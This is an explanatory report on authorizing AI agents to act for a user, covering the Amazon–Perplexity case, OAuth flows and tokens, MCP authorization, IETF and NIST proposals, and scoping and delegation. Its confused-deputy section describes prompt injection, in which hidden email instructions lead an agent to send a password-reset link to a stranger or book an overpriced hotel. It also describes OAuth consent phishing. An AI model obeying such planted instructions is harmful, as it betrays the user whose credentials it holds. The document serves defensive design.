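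Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Perplexity argued, according to Search Engine Journal's summary, that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney disagreed and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

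The main dispute in the appeal was over what to compare the Assistant to. Perplexity compared it to a browser that fills in a customer's address. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

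On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the person accessing Amazon was the user. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of such tools criminally liable.

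On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the ruling in place. The case has returned to the district court.

The ruling uses the same instrument theory as the contract rules, but on a much narrower question. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what the Assistant does. Ropes & Gray point out that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a website directly from its provider's servers. Ana may never notice whether her agent runs in her own browser or in a data centre, but her legal position could depend on it.

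The ruling also does not protect the user from legal action. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If the user is the one entering the site, then the user also breaks any rule against agents. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue users.

Amazon has good reasons to want some control over shopping agents. Automated shopping can add load to its systems and remove signals it uses to detect fraud, and Amazon has to deal with customers when an order goes wrong. Its demand that agents identify themselves seems particularly reasonable, since a relying party can hardly check an agent's authority if it thinks it is dealing with a human. A complete ban is harder to justify on these grounds. According to Mondaq, Perplexity argues that Amazon is protecting its advertising and upselling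 from a competitor, and a ban would serve that purpose as well as it serves security.

### A qualified right to delegate

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, look for a rule to separate these two motives. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. Ana could revoke this authority at any time. The agent would act as her representative without becoming the account's owner, and could do only what she may do by hand. The right would not cover scraping, defeating security checks or ignoring rate limits.

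The two economists compare three regimes. Under platform control, the platform can exclude any agent. Under user control, the account holder decides. Under certified delegation, the platform must admit agents that meet verifiable standards for authorization, security, auditing and privacy, and may exclude the rest.

In the model, the parties invest before they bargain. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join the deal. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a provider can spend 45,000 euros adapting its agent to a shopping site, which would create 120,000 euros of value. If the platform can veto access, the user, provider and platform are all indispensable and get 40,000 euros each. The provider would lose 5,000 euros, so it doesn't invest. If the platform has no veto,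 the user and provider get 60,000 euros each, which makes the investment worthwhile for the provider.

Now suppose the agent will also cause 30,000 euros of harm to the platform and other people unless the provider spends 10,000 on safety. Without an obligation, the provider has no financial reason to spend it. Certification makes that spending the price of access:

| Regime | What the provider does | Provider's profit (euros) | Net gain to everyone (euros) |
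|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | Does not invest | 0 | 0 |
| User control | Invests, skips safety | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| Certified delegation | Invests, pays for safety | 5,000 | 65,000 |

Certification is the best regime in this example partly because it is cheap. If it cost the provider more than 15,000 euros, the project would stop again, so a platform that wrote the standards could recreate its veto by making them expensive to meet. Zhang and Xu find platform control more attractive where privacy and harm to third parties are the main concerns, as they may be on a social network. Their simulations are also illustrative, so the paper explains why certification could work but doesn't measure whether it would.

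### What agent designers can borrow

The separate list of grave powers is the easiest part to copy. An agent with general access to Ana's accounts could be unable to give away money, change her recovery address or pass its authority to another agent unless she granted each of these powers by name. The rule about passing on authority matters especially because agents can hand work to one another much faster than attorneys do. Whether the agent should also ask Ana again before using one of these powers is a separate question.

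The duties are harder to transfer, because whoever holds them must be able to pay for a breach. A designer can make an agent keep complete records and produce them on request, and can train it to follow Ana's known expectations, but a person must still be legally responsible if the agent fails to do so. The provider is the natural choice for failures of its product, since it can test the agent and insure against losses across many customers. Ana is better placed to bear the cost of an unclear instruction. The Uniform Act's limit on excusing an attorney from liability suggests a minimum term for providers' contracts, barring providers from disclaiming liability for losses caused by dishonesty or recklessness.

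The most useful lesson for relying parties is that a credential should come with a rule about when they can rely on it. The Uniform Act protects a bank that lacks actual knowledge of a problem, which makes sense when an employee has to judge a paper document at a counter. Software can check a spending limit instantly, so there is less reason to protect a merchant that doesn't look. A better rule for agents would let the airline rely fully on a valid credential for purchases within its stated limits, but make the airline bear the loss on any purchase it accepts above them. The airline would then bear the loss on Ana's 1,400-euro seat, and airlines would have a reason to build systems that read the limit.

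## OAuth consent: how a user grants software access

An airline's software can enforce Ana's 900-euro limit only if it receives the limit in a form it can read. Online services usually pass limited authority to each other through OAuth 2.0, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2012. Before OAuth, people who wanted one website to use their data on another often had to give the first site their password for the second. OAuth instead gives the first site a token, which can limit its access to part of the account.

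### How Ana connects her calendar

OAuth calls the application that wants access the client. Here the client is the app through which Ana uses her AI agent. The calendar company runs two servers. Its authorization server logs people in and issues tokens, and its resource server holds the events. The agent's provider has registered the app with the calendar company beforehand and received a client ID. The flow then runs as follows:

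1. Ana presses "Connect calendar". The app redirects her browser to the authorization server with a link that contains the client ID, the access it wants, a return address and a random value that the app will check when she comes back.
2. Ana logs in on the calendar company's own page, so the agent's provider never sees her password.
3. The authorization server shows her the consent screen, and she presses "Allow".
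4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the return address with an authorization code, a random string that works once and expires within minutes.
5. The provider's server sends this code directly to the authorization server, proves that it is the registered client, and receives an access token.
6. The agent asks the resource server for Ana's events and attaches the token. The resource server checks the token and returns the events.

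Steps 4 and 5 use a code instead of sending the token through the browser because web addresses that pass through a browser can end up in its history or in server logs, where a thief could find them. A stolen token would give immediate access, whereas a stolen code is useless to anyone who can't complete step 5. In current practice, the app also generates a secret in step 1, sends only a hash of it, and reveals the secret in step 5. The authorization server checks that the secret's hash matches the one sent earlier, so only the app that started the flow can finish it.

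South and colleagues point out that OAuth's designers needed access to continue while the user is offline. This suits an agent that works overnight, but it also lets the agent keep reading Ana's calendar when she is away or has forgotten that she connected it.

### What the screen and the token leave out

A typical consent screen shows the app's name and logo, the account that Ana is about to connect, and a list of permissions in the calendar company's wording, such as "See events on all your calendars". If she agrees, the app receives a token that identifies her account, the client, the scope, the issuer and the service that should accept the token, along with an expiry time. Some tokens contain these facts as signed data, while others are random strings that the service uses to look them up.

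Neither includes Lisbon, the 900 euros or the Friday deadline. The permission to see events covers Ana's medical appointments from three years ago as well as the days around the conference. The token doesn't limit what the provider does with the events after the agent has read them. Like the log of a click, it also doesn't show what Ana understood.

An attacker can exploit OAuth consent by registering an app under a name that resembles a familiar product and sending people a link to connect it. The link opens the real company's login page, so checking the web address reveals nothing wrong, and a second login factor doesn't help because the victim really is logging in. When the victim presses "Allow", the attacker receives a genuine token. Changing the password may not end the attacker's access, since the attacker never used the password.

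Services respond by reviewing apps that ask for sensitive permissions and warning users about unverified developers. Employers can leave the decision to an administrator. These measures give the judgement to someone with more time and information than Ana has at the consent screen. AI agents will probably make that judgement harder, because a general-purpose assistant has a plausible reason to ask for mail, calendar and files together, and a malicious app would ask for the same access.

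### A valid token and an unknown actor

Suppose the calendar company notices that Ana's token was used to download ten years of appointments. The company can trace the token to her account and the provider's client ID, but the request can look the same whether Ana pressed "Export" in the provider's app or the agent decided to fetch everything after misreading an email. The client ID doesn't distinguish between agents either. If Ana runs one agent for travel and another for her taxes with the same provider, both may share that ID with the agents of all the provider's other customers.

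The requester may not even be the provider. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which can often be used by anyone who holds them. Flanagan (2026) compares them to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. In the blog post *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that people often leave agents' tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. It also says that people commonly give agents their own passwords, in which case the service doesn't even receive a client ID.

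An existing mechanism, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), can stop a thief from using a stolen token. The client creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The client then signs each request with the private key, which a thief who copies only the token doesn't have. But DPoP proves only that the requester holds the right key, so if the provider uses one key for all of Ana's agents, the service still can't tell which of them is acting.

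### Token exchange and the "act" claim

A standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) allows a token to name the user and the actor separately. The agent's software sends the authorization server two tokens, one that represents Ana and one that represents the agent. If the server's policy allows this agent to act for Ana, it returns a new token. Each entry in a token is called a claim, and the new one can include an "act" claim:

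```
{
  "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "aud": "https://api.calendar.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1797008400,
  "act": { "sub": "ana-travel-agent" }
}
```

The first two lines identify the issuer and the service that should accept the token. "sub", short for subject, is Ana, whose authority the agent is using. "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 17:00 UTC on Friday 11 December 2026. The agent appears inside "act", so the calendar company can log that the travel agent read Ana's events on her behalf, and can refuse the tax agent while still serving the travel agent.

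If the travel agent hands the hotel search to a second agent, another exchange can nest one actor inside another:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "hotel-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "ana-travel-agent" }
}
```

The outer entry names the agent now acting, and the inner entry names the agent it took over from. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this record. It lists who took part at each step but omits the limits that applied. The authorization server also writes it alone, without any proof from the agents that they handed the work on.

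### South and colleagues' three tokens

The credential that South and colleagues propose goes further by describing the agent and the task as well. It builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind many "Sign in with..." buttons. In that system an OpenID provider confirms a user's identity with a signed ID token. The proposal adds two more:

- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's capabilities and limitations, such as an inability to process video.
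- The delegation token authorises that agent to act for that user. It contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, for example a hash, together with the limits of the grant and its expiry time. It can also include a summary of the goal and an address for logging what the agent does.

Ana would log in to her OpenID provider, register the agent there, then issue the delegation token. An airline that trusts the provider could check all three tokens and confirm that they belong together. If someone attached Ana's delegation to a different agent, the hash would no longer match.

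This would close much of the gap, though the signature is the weaker part. South and colleagues want the user to sign the delegation token, partly to ensure that she "knowingly granted" the privileges it lists. Few people manage their own signing keys, so in practice some software would probably hold Ana's key and sign when she presses a button. The signature would make the grant hard to forge, but it would be no better evidence than the consent click that she understood it. South and colleagues also suggest that registration could happen automatically when a vendor creates an agent, which would be convenient but would remove one of the few moments when Ana might notice what she is setting up.

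A detailed credential also reduces privacy, because it shows each merchant a good deal about Ana and her software. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, a format that lets the holder reveal only selected facts. A hotel could then learn that the agent is allowed to book rooms for Ana without learning anything else about her. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested ways to renew and withdraw tokens, which developers would have to rebuild for verifiable credentials. South and colleagues expect hybrids of the two to be the most practical.

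### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard way to connect AI systems to tools and data. An MCP server might offer an agent a tool for searching flights or reading a calendar.

MCP uses OAuth for remote servers that need authorization. When the agent's software first contacts such a server without a token, the server rejects the request and points to a document that names the authorization server. The software then sends Ana through the flow described above. It must request a token for that MCP server, and the server must reject tokens intended for any other server. Without these rules, a careless or malicious restaurant-review server that received Ana's calendar token could use it to read her calendar.

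The 28 July 2026 version of MCP makes six refinements to how the protocol uses OAuth and OpenID Connect, covering discovery, validation and long-running workflows, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. The foundation, which oversees the protocol, notes that one deployment can involve several clients, MCP servers and authorization servers, as well as the databases and other services behind them. Ana's consent covers the agent's access to the MCP server. If that server has to fetch her events from a separate calendar company, it needs another token, and she may not see that step.

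MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to ask for passwords, and notes that requesting sensitive information this way goes against the protocol's guidance. If Ana typed her password into such a request, she would be giving it to the software directly, which is the practice OAuth was meant to end.

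### The proposals of 2026

The IETF develops standards through documents called Internet-Drafts. Anyone may submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. A working group that adopts a draft intends to develop it, but the draft is still not a standard. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes identifying agents as a recurring theme of the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco.

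*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes the most conservative proposal, a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The model describes how to combine OAuth with standards for workload identity, which companies use to give each running program its own credentials, and it defines no new protocol. The draft has authors from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, among others. *Assembly Required*, an IDPro article about the draft, argues that an agent is a workload like any other and that the industry has "an assembly gap" where others see a lack of standards.

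This reasoning works well for an agent that a company runs on its own servers, since the company already controls the program's identity. It is less convincing for Ana, who uses a consumer product with services that have no relationship with its provider. At a June meeting of WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity, Yaron Sheffer supported taking on the work but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" (IETF minutes, 2026). He wanted it to explain how the workload standards and OAuth interact, especially in authorization. The group has since adopted the draft.

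*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), a related proposal, would let an agent obtain tokens under its own identity without an administrator setting up each agent separately. It does not cover acting on behalf of a user, so it would have to be combined with something like the "act" claim to help Ana.

**AAuth for telephone calls.** *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), the older of two unrelated drafts with that name, extends OAuth to people who reach a company's AI agent by telephone or text message, where there is no browser to redirect. The agent asks the caller for personal details, such as a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a social security number. It passes them to the authorization server, which issues a token only if they match a customer.

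The design is meant to prevent a language model from opening the wrong account by garbling a detail. It relies on most combinations of details belonging to nobody. Suppose a clinic has 500 patients named John Smith. There are 10,000 possible four-digit endings and roughly 30,000 plausible birth dates. If the model gets one John Smith's birth date wrong, the chance that the wrong date and the correct digits fit another John Smith is about:

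500 ÷ (10,000 × 30,000) = 1 in 600,000

This assumes that the digits and dates are spread evenly. It protects well against accidents but does not stop an impostor who has John Smith's real details. For riskier actions, the draft adds approval by a human support worker, who sees a reason written by the AI agent. The authorization server must display that reason word for word, so a manipulated agent could show the worker a misleading one.

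**AAuth as a new protocol.** The other AAuth comes from Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, gives every running agent its own identifier and signing key, and the agent signs every request. It also introduces a person server, which Ana would choose herself and which would handle consent for all her agents. In one of the draft's five modes, the agent would get access to her calendar like this:

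1. The agent asks Ana's person server for a person token, which tells the calendar company whom it acts for but grants no permissions.
2. The agent presents this token to the calendar company and asks for access.
3. The calendar company returns a signed resource token that describes the access the agent needs.
4. The agent sends that description to the person server and can add a written justification.
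5. The person server can show Ana the request. She can question the agent before she decides, and the agent can explain itself or change what it is asking for.
6. If she agrees, the person server issues an authorization token tied to the agent's key.

Step 3 prevents the agent from describing one kind of access to Ana and obtaining another, because the calendar company supplies and signs the description. Step 5 lets Ana ask the agent why it needs the access, which an ordinary consent screen does not. But an agent hijacked by a malicious email could give a persuasive false answer, so the signed description deserves more weight than the conversation.

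Ana can also approve a "mission", a written description of the whole task that the person server can use to evaluate later requests. Hardt doesn't claim that a mission controls everything. The person server can't observe tools that the agent runs locally, so a list of approved tools only records what Ana agreed to. The protocol's only hard control is the authorization token, which covers remote services.

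Although the protocol is built on agent identity, this mode hides the agent's identifier from the calendar company. The company learns that Ana's person server vouches for the request and that a particular key signed it, but not which agent sent it or who provides that agent. Hardt wants Ana to be able to change agents without losing her standing with each service. If services could see which product she used, they could favour some products and block others. Hiding the identifier protects her from the kind of exclusion at issue in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. It also withholds information that South and colleagues would give the service, such as a warning that the agent can't process video.

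**Delegation chains.** The drafts disagree in a similar way about who should see the history when one agent passes work to another. Liu and colleagues put it in the token. Each time one agent delegates authority to another, the authorization server adds a signed record that identifies both agents and the time, and can include the limits. The scope may stay the same or narrow at each step. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, that the delegating agent also sign the record, so that a compromised authorization server can't invent a delegation. A hijacked agent would still sign with its real key. The authorization server can ask Ana to approve a delegation before it issues the token, for example when a new agent is involved.

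*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the client create narrower tokens itself. The client receives a delegation token tied to its key and uses the key to sign subordinate tokens, which can't outlast the original. Each subordinate token contains its parent, so a service can check the chain back to the authorization server. The original can also limit the chain's length. With a limit of two, Ana's agent could give the hotel agent a delegation token with a limit of one. The hotel agent could then create access tokens, but it couldn't let another agent delegate further. The method avoids a request to the authorization server at each step, but that server may then have no record of the later steps.

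Hardt removed the "act" claim from AAuth. He argues that a hotel already knows which party is calling it and can't evaluate agents two or three steps back that it has no relationship with. Naming these agents would also disclose what software Ana uses. Instead, her person server authorises each step and keeps the history. She then has one place to look when something goes wrong, but whoever runs the server also has a detailed record of what her agents do.

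The hotel mostly needs to know that the booking is authorised and within the limit. The full chain matters more to Ana or an auditor after a mistake. This favours keeping the full chain from merchants, provided an investigator can still get it without depending on the party under investigation.

The table gives the position of each draft in early December 2026, after the San Francisco meeting. The note on OpenID comes from Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*

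| Proposal | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues | Combines existing standards | Adopted by the IETF's WIMSE working group |
| AAuth, Rosenberg and White | Adds an OAuth flow for calls and texts | Expired in April 2026 |
| AAuth, Hardt | New protocol with signed requests and a person server | Individual draft, valid to 29 March 2027; also an input to work at the OpenID Foundation |
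| Delegation chain, Liu and colleagues | Adds a signed history to the token | First version, due to expire on 8 December 2026 |
| Delegated authorization, Li and colleagues | Lets clients issue narrower tokens | Third version, valid to 7 January 2027 |

### NIST's work on agent identity

Companies and US agencies often follow NIST's guidance, though NIST can't settle these disputes. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to AI agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

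The August blog post draws on those responses. NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them, and using short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. It considers OAuth a good starting point and says the tools for such tokens already exist. It is less confident about consumers, because a company has little control over the agent a customer brings. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords unless the secure way to connect an agent is also the easy way. It plans further blog posts, an online resource hub and formal publications.

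### Extend OAuth or start again

Hardt argues that agents break assumptions OAuth relies on. A client ID is valid only at the server that issued it, and OAuth expects the client to register before its first request. That was manageable when a developer connected an app to a handful of services, but an agent may discover a hotel's booking system in the middle of a task. Hardt cites as evidence MCP, which adopted OAuth and soon needed a way for clients to register automatically. Automatic registration left the same agent with a different ID at every server. OAuth also has no equivalent of a mission, and no server that the user chooses to represent her everywhere.

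DPoP already addresses the objection about stolen bearer tokens, although services have to adopt it. MCP has since added a way for clients to identify themselves by a web address they control, which gives the app a portable identity but doesn't distinguish one running agent from another. The objection about who represents the user is harder to address with a small extension. In ordinary OAuth, Ana's consents are scattered across the companies that hold her data, and each company designs its own consent screen. A person server would put her consents in one place, under her control.

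The case for extending OAuth is mainly practical. Services already run it, and developers have libraries for it and have had years to find its common failures. A new protocol helps Ana only when her airline, hotel and calendar company accept it. Hardt says adoption of User-Managed Access, an earlier OAuth extension for sharing across organisations, stalled because the parties did not agree on what permissions meant. AAuth avoids that problem by leaving the meaning of a mission to the person server, but services would still have to decide which person servers to trust.

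The two approaches are also closer than the dispute suggests. A service can keep its existing OAuth system behind AAuth, and each party can adopt AAuth separately. For Ana's calendar, where the provider and the calendar company already have a connection, token exchange and key-bound tokens would close most of the gap with much less work. AAuth has more to offer when her agent approaches a small hotel in Lisbon that has never heard of the agent's provider. Today, an agent in that position often fills in the hotel's web form as if it were Ana.

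## Scope: stating what the agent may do

OAuth and its proposed successors carry a grant from Ana to a service, but they mostly don't specify what it should contain. A scope lists actions, resources and amounts, and a verb such as "book" is too vague to define an action. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. In the paper's example, "notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. A grant might cover drafting the message but not sending it, even if the text is the same.

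### Capability, permission and intent

An agent's capabilities are everything it can do with its tools and credentials. Its permissions are what the grant allows, and the principal's intent is what she wanted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an available tool shows only what an agent can call. Even so, people often treat a capability as a permission.

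Suppose Ana's agent has her card number and software that can edit her calendar. She has permitted it only to read the calendar and buy one flight for up to 900 euros.

| Action | Can the agent do it? | May it? | Did Ana want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an 850-euro flight for the conference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buy an 850-euro flight for the wrong week | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buy a 1,400-euro seat | Yes | No | No |
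| Move a dentist's appointment that clashes with the flight | Yes | No | Probably |

Each mismatch needs a different remedy. A spending check can stop the 1,400-euro purchase but not the flight for the wrong week, because Ana's grant doesn't limit the dates. To prevent that, she would need to set a narrower scope or review the booking before the agent makes it. For the dentist's appointment, the agent has to ask for more authority, even if it is right about what she wants.

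### What a plain scope leaves out

In ordinary OAuth, a scope is a short label such as "calendar.read" or "payments". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a label like "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or any limit on the content.

Ana's labels have the same gaps. As on the consent screen, "calendar.read" covers years of old appointments and does not restrict who sees them afterwards. It also does not limit how often the agent may read them. "payments" is worse because it does not specify a payee, a maximum amount or a number of purchases, so the agent could buy the right flight five times and stay within its scope.

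The narrowest workable scope also depends on how the agent plans to do the task. To find Ana's conference registration, it could search her whole mailbox, or it could ask her to forward one email. A designer who starts from the first plan will conclude that the agent needs the mailbox, though the task doesn't require it. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to compare plans before asking for more access. In their notation, the agent looks for an adequate plan π such that

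A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs, G is the set the current grant provides, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The agent asks for a wider grant only if it finds no such plan. This has a cost, since forwarding the email takes Ana some effort, and a plan with less access may give a poorer result.

### Writing the grant as a structured request

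*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, extends OAuth to allow much more precise requests. It explains that a plain scope can't express a request such as a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. The extension adds a parameter called "authorization_details", which holds a list of structured objects. Each object has a type, which determines what other fields it may contain.

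Before anyone can write Ana's grant this way, she has to settle whether her 900 euros must cover the hotel. Say she decides that it is for the flight alone and allows another 350 euros for the hotel. The payment part of the request could then look like this:

```
[
  {
    "type": "https://pay.example/purchase",
    "actions": ["pay", "cancel"],
    "payee_class": "airline",
    "budget": { "currency": "EUR", "total": "900.00" },
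    "max_purchases": 1,
    "deadline": "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z"
  },
  {
    "type": "https://pay.example/purchase",
    "actions": ["pay", "cancel"],
    "payee_class": "hotel",
    "budget": { "currency": "EUR", "total": "350.00" },
    "max_purchases": 1,
    "deadline": "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z"
  }
]
```

RFC 9396 defines "type" and "actions", along with optional common fields for locations, kinds of data, privileges and the identifier of a particular resource. The budget, payee class, purchase count and deadline are invented for this example, and work only if Ana's payment company defines them for this type of request and enforces them. A server must reject a request that contains an unknown type or field. If it ignored an unknown "budget" field instead, it would issue a token without the limit.

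The two purchases need separate objects because a single object requests every combination of the values it lists. If an app lists "read" and "write" access to "contacts" and "photos" in one object, it asks to read and write both. An app that only needs to read contacts and write photos should send two objects.

When the authorization server asks for consent, it must show the user everything the request contains. So Ana could see the 900 euros, the airline and the Friday deadline on her screen. With an ordinary scope, she would see something like "Make payments".

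Every company can define its own types, so an agent that has just discovered a small hotel's booking system won't know which fields that system accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that servers publish machine-readable descriptions of their types. That would help the agent fill in the fields, but a hotel's "deadline" might still mean the last day to book while an airline's means the last day to pay.

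Structured fields also can't capture everything Ana wants. She could add a "purpose" field reading "Lisbon conference", but the payment company can't judge whether a purchase serves that purpose. It can instead check details such as the route and travel dates, if the airline supplies them. Each extra field excludes more unwanted purchases, but takes time to fill in and may rule out a sensible option, such as flying home a day later for half the price.

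### Handing part of the authority to another agent

When Ana's travel agent passes work on, attenuation should limit each further agent to the strict subset of resources that its sub-task requires, as Tomašev and colleagues put it. If S₁ is the travel agent's scope, S₂ the hotel agent's and S₃ the payment agent's, attenuation means

S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁

For Ana's hotel, the two hops could narrow the grant as follows:

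| Agent | Actions | Payees | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent (S₁) | Pay, cancel | Any hotel | 350 euros |
| Hotel agent (S₂) | Pay, cancel | Hotels in Lisbon | 350 euros |
| Payment agent (S₃) | Pay | Hotel Aurora | 320 euros |

The payment agent can't pay 340 euros, although the hotel agent could. If the hotel agent writes 400 euros into the last row by mistake, a service that checks only the final credential would accept a payment of 380. One that checks every link computes S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃, the set of actions that all three scopes allow, and refuses anything above 350.

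Macaroons are one kind of token that works this way. The holder can add conditions, called caveats, that restrict how, where, when or by whom the authority may be used. According to Surapani and colleagues, an agent could make a narrower token for a sub-agent by adding a recipient, a time limit or a maximum number of uses. Adding a caveat can only shrink the set of permitted actions. But the service that receives the token has to be able to interpret the caveat. For example, a payment company can't enforce a "hotels in Lisbon" caveat if it doesn't know where its merchants are.

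Scopes are easy to compare when they are numeric limits, but most other kinds are hard to compare. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to tell whether one structured request asks for less than another, because each company defines what its fields mean. For example, "write" may include "read" on one calendar service but not on another. A general-purpose server therefore can't verify that S₂ ⊆ S₁ without knowing the rules for that type of request.

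A chain of agents can overspend even if each one passes on no more authority than it has. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and sends out two purchasing agents, each of which may also buy one. If Ana's travel agent sends two hotel agents to search in parallel, each with the full 350 euros, each can spend its limit on a room, and Ana pays 700 euros for two. Giving each agent 175 euros would keep the total within budget but might leave neither able to afford a room.

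A shared record of the budget can keep two agents from spending the same money. Before paying, an agent reserves the amount it needs, and the system checks the balance and makes the reservation in one indivisible step. If a 350-euro hotel booking times out, the system should keep that amount reserved until it has confirmed whether the booking went through. Services often detect a repeated order by its identifier, but the agent may try another hotel instead, and that order will have a new identifier.

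### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone else misleads into using its legitimate authority for their own purpose. Tomašev and colleagues cite Hardy (1988) for the problem and describe an outsider tricking an agent into misusing its valid credentials.

Suppose a stranger emails Ana a message that looks like a conference update but contains a hidden instruction to find the latest password-reset link in her mailbox and send it to an address the stranger controls. The stranger can't read Ana's mail, but her agent can, and it is also allowed to send mail to arrange the trip. If the agent follows the instruction, the stranger gets the link. The mail service's authentication and scope checks don't prevent this, because the agent's token is valid and both operations are permitted.

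This happens because the service checks whose authority the agent is using but not who prompted the action. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping and checking two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the information behind an action came from. Together they would show that Ana allowed the agent to send mail, but that the recipient's address came from a message written by a stranger, who has no authority to choose recipients.

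Ana wants the agent to read the conference dates in an email and act on them, so outside content has to have some influence. Zhou and Zhang limit the kind of decision each source may influence. A trusted directory may supply the address of a recipient Ana has already approved. An instruction in a document to copy in somebody else would widen the grant, and only Ana or someone she has authorised can agree to that. They also warn that restricting the form of an answer isn't enough. A source that may reply only "yes" or "no" can still cause confidential data to be released if the question is whether to release it.

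CaMeL, one system in the survey, separates planning a task from processing outside data. It tracks which values depend on which sources and checks those dependencies when the agent calls a tool. A design like this could let an email supply a date without letting it add a step to the plan.

A narrow scope helps even when an agent is deceived. Ibrahim and Li describe a document-reading agent that encounters a malicious instruction to publish a company's code. The instruction may affect the agent's reasoning, but the attempt fails because the agent has no access to the code repository. Ana could similarly allow her agent to send mail only to the conference organisers. But a scope does not prevent misuse within it. If a hidden instruction persuades the agent to choose an overpriced 340-euro hotel, the purchase passes every check on her grant.

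The password theft also shows why checking each step separately can fail. Reading a message and sending one are both usually harmless, and the damage comes from doing them in that order with that content. Armesto and Kolb therefore apply a second test to the whole sequence, covering such things as order, cumulative risk and whether the same party may both draft and approve a payment. The requirement is sound, but someone has to write the rules, and there are far more possible sequences than steps.

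### Two formal accounts of a grant

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, which can be combined:

| Type | What it would mean for Ana |
|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do anything she may do |
| Scoped | It may only read her calendar and book travel |
| Conditional | It may read her work mail only from the company network |
| Depth-bounded | It may pass work to one more agent, which may not pass it on |
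| Temporal | It may act until Friday |
| Group | It may act only if both Ana and her manager agree |

Ibrahim and Li treat full delegation as equivalent to classical impersonation, so it is a poor default. Under any type of delegation, an agent gets access to a resource only if three conditions hold when it requests access. The authority must trace back to a person who may use that resource, the agent must have an active session in a suitable context, and the resource must fall within what the person delegated. They call the result the agent's authorization envelope.

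Under their main theorem, every access the system allows an agent meets these conditions if the permission rules are well formed. An agent can therefore never use Ana's delegation to open a file she couldn't open herself. The guarantee covers permission but not intent. Ana may open every file in her tax folder, but the theorem doesn't establish whether her AI travel agent should.

Tests on synthetic versions of two permission systems, modelled on Google Drive and Slack, also measured speed. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, about 30% longer than without the agent rules. The mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks were much slower. These delays would hardly matter for booking a trip. The tests did not involve real agents, so they don't show how often the rules would stop a harmful action or block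 a useful one.

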